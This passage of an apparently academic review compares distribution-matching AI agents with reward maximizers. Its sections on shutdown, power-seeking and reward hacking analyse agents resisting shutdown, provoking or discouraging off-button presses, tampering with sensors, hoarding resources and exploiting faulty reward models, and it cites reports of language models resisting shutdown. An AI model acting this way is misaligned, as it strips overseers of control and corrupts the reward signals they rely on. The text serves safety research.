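If the agent also uses a target over states to interpret its observations, its beliefs shift towards what it prefers, as the heating controller's estimate of the temperature did. Suppose half of the robot's parcels actually break, and its scanner misreads one parcel in five. When the scanner reports a broken parcel, the correct probability that the parcel is intact is 20%. But if the robot uses its 90/10 target as its prior, the odds that the parcel is intact are 9 × ¼, or 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The robot thinks far more of its parcels are intact than really are, so it has less reason to drive carefully.

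In Hafner and colleagues' framework, perception and action share one target, so this can happen if the preferences concern hidden states. The designer can avoid it by adding the preferences as a separate reward factor that depends only on the inputs, because the preferences then do not affect how the agent interprets an input it has already received. But an agent can satisfy preferences over inputs by using a delusion box. A designer who uses one distribution for everything therefore risks either biased beliefs or an agent that tampers with its sensors. Keeping the world model separate from a target over states avoids both, provided the model describes the sensors correctly.

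Hafner and colleagues also point out that when an agent minimizes the joint divergence directly, its internal representations change both to explain past inputs and to support later actions. They see this as an advantage over standard active inference, where the value of future information affects only the choice of actions. It could make exploration more effective, but it also means that accuracy about the past is not all that shapes what the agent represents.

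### Planning as if luck will help

An agent can also be too optimistic about the future. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how this happens in control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. For each step, the designer adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where the reward r is never positive. The agent assumes every answer is "yes" and infers which actions it would then have taken.

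This works if each action has a certain outcome. Otherwise, assuming success also changes what the agent believes about chance. The value of taking action a in state s becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. An ordinary planner would use the average, E[V(s′)]. In Levine's formula, one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely.

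Suppose a shortcut gets the robot to its customer on time in 10% of trips, for a reward of 0, and lands the robot in a canal in the other 90%, for a reward of −10. The main road always makes the robot late, for a reward of −3.

| Method | Value of shortcut | Value of main road | How often the robot takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume success | −2.3 | −3 | 67% |
| Use the true chances | −9 | −3 | 0.25% |

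The robot that assumes it will succeed plans as if the shortcut would work 99.96% of the time. The second row uses Levine's fix, which lets the assumption of success affect which actions the robot chooses but not the probabilities of each action's outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same correction.

When the agent can control only its own actions, the fix is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the actual distribution to the target. So a matcher that correctly predicts the results of its actions is not prone to this kind of optimism.

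Todorov's version of KL control uses the same log of an average exponential. The formula is correct there because the controller can change the probabilities of outcomes, subject to a penalty. Making the shortcut certain to succeed would incur a penalty of log 10, or 2.3 nats. A robot that used the formula without this ability would plan as if it could make the shortcut succeed, and nine in ten of its attempts would end in the canal.

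Optimism can also make an agent idle. Hafner and colleagues note that an agent that can influence its future inputs should not assume they already follow the target, because it would then have no need to act. For example, a robot has no reason to drive carefully if it believes that 90% of its parcels will arrive intact however it drives.

### Mistaking actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related error in agents that use one probability model for both predicting and acting. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model has learned from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. Without that information, the model picks a box at random and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. Because the expert was always right, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize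 being in the box it picked, although the true probability is one half.

To avoid this, the agent has to treat its own actions as interventions. It can learn from what happens after it opens a box, but its choice of box is not evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an agent treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. A loss divides those odds by three, so a losing pull still doubles them, and the agent can become more confident in an arm that keeps losing. In one of three sample runs, the agent pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a different wrong arm in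 another run and found the best one in the third. When the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it moved towards the best arm in all three runs.

The error matters for any agent that treats its target as known information about the future. Ortega and colleagues explain that an agent that plans by assuming a desired outcome can fail for the same reason, because the assumption gives it false information about hidden facts. Hafner and colleagues likewise require agents to treat their past actions as interventions. A delivery robot that learned from drivers who listened to traffic reports, for example, might make the error by taking its own choice of road as a sign that the road is clear. The problem disappears if the robot hears the reports too, and is small if other observations reveal nearly as much about the traffic.

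### Resources and options

The main reason to expect a matcher to leave the world's resources alone is that it can finish its task. The first formal results on power-seeking were about reward maximizers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½, and a state from which it can settle in the better of two states has a power of ⅔. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

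*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. In its simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if it goes left, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. For every utility function that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with that of the cherry or the apple gives two others that make a fruit the best outcome. The general argument requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that such a swap changes a choice of death into a choice of survival. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the argument applies to any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. It doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left.

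Matching is also retargetable, although it doesn't depend only on expected utility. Suppose the target gives one of the three outcomes a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each.

| Outcome with 80% of the target | How often the matcher dies | How often a maximizer with the same favourite dies |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 80% | 100% |
| Cherry | 10% | 0% |
| Apple | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 33% | 33% |

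Averaged over the three targets, the matcher survives at least as often as the maximizer. However, Turner and Tadepalli's results concern most possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such theorems don't establish the strong claim behind arguments that power-seeking AI threatens humanity.

For a particular target, we can calculate what an option is worth to a matcher. When hot weather kept the heating controller from making the room cool, the smallest divergence it could reach rose from zero to 0.42 bits. Every outcome in the target is therefore worth keeping available to a matcher. A maximizer with the same target loses nothing, because it keeps the room mild anyway. A matcher can therefore have more reason than a maximizer to preserve its options, although outcomes outside the target have no value for it.

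The harder problem is that an agent that has reached its target may still have an incentive to secure it. Suppose the delivery robot can match its target proportions exactly, but there is a 5% chance that a permanent fault will make it break every parcel. If its target covers only a single delivery, it can compensate by aiming for 94.7% intact parcels when it is working, which keeps the overall probability of an intact parcel at 90%. But if the target covers a run of 100 independent deliveries, the robot can't compensate, because a fault would break all 100 parcels and the target gives that outcome almost no probability.

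| Chance of a fault before the first delivery | Approximate divergence over 100 deliveries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3 nats |
| 1% | 2.2 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.22 nats |
| 0.01% | 0.022 nats |

Spare parts, backup power and protection from interference could all reduce the risk, so the robot has a reason to acquire them. Each further precaution still reduces the risk, but by less. Over 10,000 deliveries, the divergences would be about 100 times larger.

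A maximizer whose utility has a fixed upper limit has much the same incentive, since it can nearly always make the best result a little more certain. The robot likewise has no reason to stop at a reasonable number of spare parts if its target covers only parcels. Including the number of spare parts it owns in the target would give it a reason, because hoarding them would then move it away from the target.

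### Shutdown

An agent that tampers with its own inputs could still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. A reward learner with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. In a simplified case, they argue that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. A matcher with a box that draws observations from its target also has a reason to protect itself and the box, unless losing them is probable under its target.

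A matcher without a box may resist shutdown too, especially if its target describes what a surviving system normally does. Suppose a robot has run on 999 of the last 1,000 days, and its target assigns a probability of 0.001 to being off tomorrow. If its owner decides to switch it off, complying has a divergence of 6.9 nats and staying on has a divergence of 0.001, so minimizing surprise favors resisting the shutdown.

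Giving shutdown a higher probability can create the opposite problem. If the target is for the robot to be off on 10% of days and its owner never switches it off, the robot will try to get itself switched off one day in ten. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents it, Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems show that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions often try to prevent or cause it, even when that means giving something up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

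A designer could instead make the target depend on the button. By the chain rule, the robot's divergence is then the sum of two terms, one for how often someone presses the button and one for what the robot does in each case. If the target is to stop after a press and otherwise deliver parcels, the second term can make the robot obey. But the first term gives the robot a preference about how often people press the button. Suppose the target gives a press a 1% chance each day. If the owner would press the button on 5% of days, the first term is 0.041 nats and the robot gains by discouraging presses. If the owner would never press it, the term is 0.010 nats and the robot gains by provoking a press.

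Dropping the first term doesn't fully solve the problem. If the robot can deliver only 80% of parcels intact, its divergence is 0.044 nats on a working day and zero on a day when it stops as instructed. It would therefore prefer someone to press the button. To make it indifferent, the designer would also have to give working and stopping equal scores, and keep them equal as the robot's abilities changed.

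*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a class of environments with an off switch and a way to tamper with rewards, no single reward function can make a reward maximizer meet all five of the original criteria for corrigibility. The theorem doesn't cover matchers, since they don't maximize a fixed reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that it says can change any goal so that an agent shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Before using this method for a matcher, a designer would need to check that it still works when the goal is a divergence, which scores a whole distribution instead of individual outcomes.

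*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposed solution, an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter histories. An ordinary matcher can't have incomplete preferences, because the KL divergence gives every plan a number and so ranks all the plans. The designer would have to change the decision rule so that the agent compared only plans of the same length.

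Vincent Conitzer takes almost the opposite approach. In his proposal, summarized in *The Law of Stop*, the agent's main goal is to shut itself down, but its containment prevents this, and it does useful work as a secondary goal. If it becomes capable enough to defeat the containment, it shuts itself down. A matcher could have a similar design if its target made shutdown almost certain. The risk is that such an agent might find it easier to alarm its overseers into switching it off than to escape.

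*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish which found that unfinished tasks cause some frontier language models to resist shutdown. This is not evidence about matchers in particular, but a matcher that has to maintain a distribution indefinitely always has an unfinished task.

*The Veto Variable* reports an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. If a matcher learned its target from records of robots that always stopped when told to, the target would assign obedience a high probability. But the records would also contain a typical rate of shutdowns, and unless the designer removed that rate from the target, the robot would have a reason to influence its owner to shut it down about that often.

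## Errors in the target distribution

A matcher with a fixed target, accurate sensors and correct beliefs can still cause harm if its target is wrong. Some errors do little damage. Suppose the owner of the heated room wants it mild half of the time, but the designer types 52% by mistake. A perfect matcher then makes the room mild 52% of the time, so its behaviour is off by the same two percentage points as the target. A maximizer can be more sensitive to small errors. If it assigns two outcomes almost equal value, an error of 0.01 that reverses their order makes it switch from always producing one to always producing the other.

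Matching protects less well against errors about rare, harmful outcomes. If the target assigns a fire a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the agent starts a thousand times as many fires as it would with the correct target. Designers also usually calculate the target from a reward instead of writing down the probabilities directly, and a modest error in the reward can become a very large error in the target. Language model training is the largest test of this problem.

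### Language model training as matching

A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty equal to b times the KL divergence of the trained model from the original model, which serves as the base distribution.

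In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this penalty turns the training into distribution matching. By the identity that links rewards to targets, the best model matches a target proportional to the base times exp(r/b). Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and cite examples from translation, dialogue and code. They add that some methods that minimize a divergence aren't equivalent to reward maximization, yet perform about as well. They conclude that the training works because it matches a target, not because it maximizes reward.

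This argument is about fluency and variety, and doesn't show that matching protects against a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit errors in reward models, and they distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate the right one. Better matching fixes only the second problem, and if the target is wrong, it brings the model closer to the wrong behaviour.

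*GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, shows how an error gets into the target. For any two outputs,

τ(x₁) / τ(x₂) = [p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂)] × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / b)

where p₀ is the base. If the base rates two images equally, the reward alone decides which one the target favours. The base can outweigh an error only if it makes the overrated output improbable enough. Suppose it gives some bad kind of answer one chance in a million, and every other answer has the same reward. If the reward model overrates the bad answer by 10b, the target gives it a probability of about 2%. If it overrates it by 14b, the probability is 55%, and at 20b it is 99.8%. A perfect matcher would then give the bad answer almost every time, with a divergence of zero from its target.

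### Catastrophic Goodhart

A developer might respond by keeping the model within a small KL divergence of the base. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this doesn't always help. They treat the reward model's score, the proxy, as the true value plus an error. The problem arises when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Their argument has four steps:

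1. Choose a large number t and consider the outcomes that the proxy overrates by at least t.
2. Move a share c/t of the probability onto those outcomes, and otherwise behave like the base.
3. The average proxy score rises by about c, because c/t × t = c.
4. The KL divergence is roughly the share times the log of the ratio between the share and the outcomes' base probability. With heavy tails, it shrinks to zero as t grows.

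Suppose the base gives the overrated outcomes a probability of one in a million. Moving 1% of the probability onto them produces a KL divergence from the base of only about 0.08 nats. If the proxy overrates them by 10,000, its average rises by 100. The table's other rows use rarer outcomes with larger errors, assuming that the probability of an error above t is t^(−1.5).

| Overrated by | Base probability | Share moved | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence |
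|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 100 | 0.001 nats |
| 100 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.00001 nats |

The agent gets a much higher score while its true value stays about the same as the base's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), the same rise of 100 would have a divergence of about 100 nats in every row. A KL limit is therefore effective against light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit. They concede that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

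Heavy tails can also leave the training with no target distribution to match. The factor exp(r/b) grows faster than a heavy tail shrinks, whatever the value of b, so the target's total weight is infinite and cannot be scaled to 1, as with the unlimited paperclips. Reward minus the penalty then has no maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) accordingly defines the target only for rewards with an upper limit. A real language model chooses among a finite number of texts, so its reward has a maximum and the target exists, but nearly all of the target's probability may lie on the most overrated texts.

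Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings to which Starling gave unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search may have missed worse errors, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

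### Training with a faulty reward

A KL penalty can also fail when the errors are less extreme. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), earlier experiments had found that an explicit penalty gave a model more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program usually marks each answer right or wrong, and offers an explanation. The penalty depends on the model and the base model but not on which answers are really correct, so it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

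Some faulty rewards also let a model gain a lot of reward while staying close to its original distribution. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a model that trains without an answer key and earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can get full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. If it originally answers "7" to a question 10% of the time, always answering "7" has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original model, however long the reasoning before the answer. The proposed remedy leaves the final answer out of both the reward and the KL penalty when updating the model. The model can then become more consistent only by changing its reasoning, and the KL divergence of collapsing the reasoning grows with the length of the reasoning.

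In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models earned reward for being certain of their own answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty with b = 0.005 slowed the collapse into short, uniform answers but didn't prevent it. In a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty preserved some variety under two of the four measures of certainty, but accuracy improved little.

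Two training runs can have the same target and exploit its errors to different degrees. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a method that periodically resets the base model to the current model. In theory, k stages of this training with penalty b have the same target as a single stage with penalty b/k. The proxy rewards were indeed similar in the experiments, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

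### When the base is an imitation

Developers want a model to stay close to people they trust, but the base model has only learned to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that being close to an imitator in KL divergence doesn't imply being close to the people it imitates. Suppose trusted drivers never throw parcels, but an imitator trained on limited data gives throwing a probability of 1%. The drivers' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but throws one parcel in a hundred, so its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

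Their main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Data from before the event doesn't change their relative weights. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it runs.

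More training data hardly helps. It only rules out events that have already happened as unprecedented ones, and the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex extremely slowly as the data grows.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which wrote a student's lines in a conversation. An agent with Mixtral as its base wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. When the agent could diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the conversation had gone quiet.

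With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. That limit allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in one of 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred Mixtral's own teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

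The results come from only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They show that an agent can switch to simple, unusual behaviour at a small KL divergence, but not that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple, which must also be true for the theorem to be worrying.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If one plausible hypothesis is that drivers never throw parcels, throwing gets a probability of zero. The probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted person. The design comes from *Fully General Online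 Imitation Learning* (2021), which showed that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control remain unlikely with the imitator. The imitator requires too much computation to run as defined, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

### Penalties that grow faster

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes huge ratios far more heavily than KL divergence does:

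χ²(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x)² / p₀(x) − 1

In the first row of the Goodhart table, the ratio is 10,000. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a chi-squared penalty on the states an agent visits. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ under the base's behaviour, and define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward is lower than the base's. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base, they prove that

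true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

They penalize visited states because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step, and although every action looks ordinary, the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength found for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the rows have different scales.

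| Task | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In glucose control, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalizing states as well as actions, and little from replacing KL with chi-squared. In the tomato test, the switch to chi-squared makes the bigger difference. In a fifth test, on a language model, the base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94, but the KL runs varied by 0.27, so the test barely distinguishes the two penalties. A designer who can't measure the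 true reward also couldn't be sure of picking the best penalty strength.

Chi-squared divergence limits the rise in the average proxy score only if the proxy's variance under the base distribution is finite. In the example in the Goodhart table, that variance is infinite. The divergence falls from 100 to 10 to 1 across the three rows, but the average proxy score rises by 100 in each row.

Rényi divergences are a family that includes the KL divergence at order 1, log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and the log of the largest probability ratio at infinite order. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the rise in the proxy, for heavy tails that still fall faster than any power of t.

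Zhang and colleagues then trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to make the tails heavier. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The pattern was similar when a model searched for meaningless strings that a reward model overrates, a more natural source of extreme scores. However, the researchers gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as the KL divergence. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stricter penalty.

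### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the probability ratio directly. It ranks the base's outcomes by their proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 1%, no outcome becomes more than 100 times as probable as under the base, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the base's, however wrong the proxy is. An outcome with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000 under the quantilizer. If the proxy overrates that outcome by 10,000, the error adds at most 1 to the average score, compared with 100 in the Goodhart example.

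This quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base. An agent constrained only by that same KL limit could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome to 38%.

A quantilizer is also a matcher. Its target is the base restricted to the top 1% and scaled up, so the protection comes from the shape of the target. The usual target also has a cap if the reward is bounded. For rewards from 0 to 1, no outcome gets more than exp(1/b) times its base probability. This factor is about 94 when b = 0.22, but when b = 0.005 it is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to give any protection. Many developers already use a simpler, related method in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best. This method can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it is under the base.

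The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues analysed an agent that takes any action whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base's. The cap's protection also depends on the base. If the base causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs, the 1% quantilizer could cause one in every ten, and if the base is a learned imitator, the cap doesn't correct the imitator's errors. The cap must also apply to whole histories, because an agent that may double the probability of each action can make a history of 20 actions about a million times as probable.

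### Loss of diversity

Much of the recent research on KL penalties uses rewards that are mostly correct, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. It is evidence about the variety of a model's answers, not about whether matching a target distribution prevents reward hacking. Researchers mainly try to explain why models trained this way are right more often on a single try but, given many tries, may solve fewer problems than before, and sometimes fewer than the base model.

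One explanation is that the target has little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings put most of the target's probability on one kind of answer. With b = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. Equally good answers keep the odds they had in the base, so if the base uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, the target does too. Even a model that matches this target perfectly will lack variety. The 2026 conference version describes a fix that raises the reward for good answers the base rarely gives. In this example, a bonus of 4.6b for the rarer method would make the two equally probable. The fix increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

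Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. When the divergence is averaged over the model's own distribution, it only weakly penalizes the model for dropping answers that the base would give. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions during training and found that a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence from model to base, while the divergence from base to model fell much more slowly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore approximates the opposite direction within each group of sampled answers. But reversing the penalty alone is unlikely to be enough, since GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction can fail, as did *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026).

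Dymetman shows that a trained model can lose variety even when its target has plenty. If answers are simply right or wrong, then as b approaches zero the target approaches the base restricted to right answers, in their original proportions. A real network usually can't match that distribution exactly, so training has to produce an approximation. In an example with three right answers and two wrong ones, one candidate is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Once b is below about 0.06, the second scores better on the objective. Training directly on the restricted base isn't possible with the usual KL direction, because wrong answers have zero probability under the target but some probability under any ordinary language model.

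*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so rare successes receive a larger reward. This reward changes as the agent's behaviour changes, as does the log ratio that moves a distribution-matching agent towards its target.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method designed to match a distribution of rewards. The researchers trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. On average, FlowRL did 10.0% better than GRPO, a standard training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, and 5.1% better than PPO, an older algorithm. It also produced more varied solutions.

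FlowRL's target is the base distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, and GRPO with a KL penalty already has a target of this form. Comparing FlowRL with GRPO therefore compares two algorithms and their settings, and doesn't isolate the effect of matching a target. In FlowRL's target, before an adjustment for the length of the answer, increasing an answer's reward by one standard deviation multiplies its odds by e¹⁵, or about 3 million. If the reward favoured a wrong answer, the target would favour that answer too.

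Matching may not describe current training. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty. In 2026, Dymetman described the penalty as part of the dominant method for reasoning models, but noted that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. These papers don't show what the largest companies do with their own models. Without the penalty, or an equivalent built into the reward, training maximizes reward, so reward hacking by the resulting model is not evidence about matching.

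## How to write down a target distribution

A fair comparison between a target distribution and a reward function requires both to concern outcomes. Some proponents of active inference recommend target distributions because good reward functions are hard to write. Sajid and colleagues ask, for example, whether a heating controller should earn reward only for turning the heating on in winter. They argue that active inference bypasses such problems by replacing the reward function with preferences over outcomes. A target for room temperature avoids rewarding the wrong action, but so does a reward for mild temperatures.

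### What the designer has to decide

A maximizer behaves the same way if its designer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies every reward by the same positive number. With two outcomes, the designer therefore only has to know which is better, while a target requires an exact share for each. With n outcomes, a maximizer's choices depend on n − 2 numbers and a matcher's on n − 1, so by this count a target takes slightly more work to specify than a reward. The extra number sets how sharply the target concentrates on the best outcomes.

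The designer also chooses what the target covers:

| The target covers | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The designer can compare it directly with the agent's records | The agent can match it by tampering with its sensors |
| States of the world | Tampering with sensors brings the agent no closer to it | The agent needs an accurate model of the world and of its sensors |
| Whole histories | The agent keeps to its plans if the histories include everything relevant | There are far too many histories to list |

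Even ten deliveries, each intact or broken, have 1,024 possible histories. Designers can reduce the target to a single number by treating the deliveries as independent, but the agent then tries to make them independent.

Indifference is also harder to express in a target. Suppose the delivery robot's designer doesn't care whether customers' gates are open or shut, and gives each state a probability of ½. A robot that always shuts the gate then has a divergence of 0.69 nats, more than six times the divergence from never breaking a parcel under the 90/10 target. A matcher will therefore leave half the gates open. A maximizer with the same target ignores the gates, because equal probabilities add the same amount to every plan's score. To make a matcher ignore them, the designer has to leave gates out of the target.

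If the target covers several things that matter, its probabilities also determine how the agent trades them off. Suppose a robot should deliver 60% of parcels on time, and its designer is choosing between 99% and 99.9% as the share that should arrive intact. Treating damage and lateness as independent, the divergences in nats are:

| Plan | Target of 99% intact | Target of 99.9% intact |
|---|---|---|
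| Drive fast: 95% intact, 60% on time | 0.041 | 0.148 |
| Drive slowly: 99% intact, 40% on time | 0.081 | 0.095 |

The robot drives fast under the 99% target and slowly under the 99.9% target. A designer who raises this one probability also gives punctuality less weight, perhaps without noticing.

Finally, the designer has to decide which outcomes get a probability of zero. A zero makes every plan with any risk of that outcome infinitely bad. A very small probability keeps the penalty finite, but it has to be extremely small to have much effect. For a 1% risk of fire to count as heavily as breaking every parcel does under the 90/10 target, the target probability of a fire must be about 1 in 10¹⁰². Nobody could arrive at that number by asking how often fires should happen. Choosing it is the same task as choosing a negative reward for fires.

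### Hard and soft goals on a small grid

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested how some of these choices affect an active inference agent. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid without obstacles and had to reach the bottom right corner. The agents could see which square they were on, but had to learn where each move led and infer which moves they had made. Each episode lasted five steps, enough for four moves, so there were 256 possible plans. Only six of these reached the goal, each with two moves down and two right.

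The target was a distribution over the agent's position. A hard target put nearly all the probability on one square, and a soft target spread it out according to distance from that square. Some agents had a separate target for each step, and these intermediate goals marked out a route. The others had the final goal as their target at every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

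| Target | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents, in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with some failures in several episodes even after the 17th |
| Soft, without intermediate goals | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, without intermediate goals | A smaller drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |

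Without intermediate goals, agents with soft targets spent 15% of their steps at the goal and agents with hard targets spent 14.2%. With ten agents of each kind, this difference is too small to favour either target. The maximum possible was 20%, because the shortest route takes four of the five steps.

Intermediate goals improved performance, but agents with hard intermediate goals learned less about where other moves led because they found one successful plan and kept to it. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, although they didn't test this.

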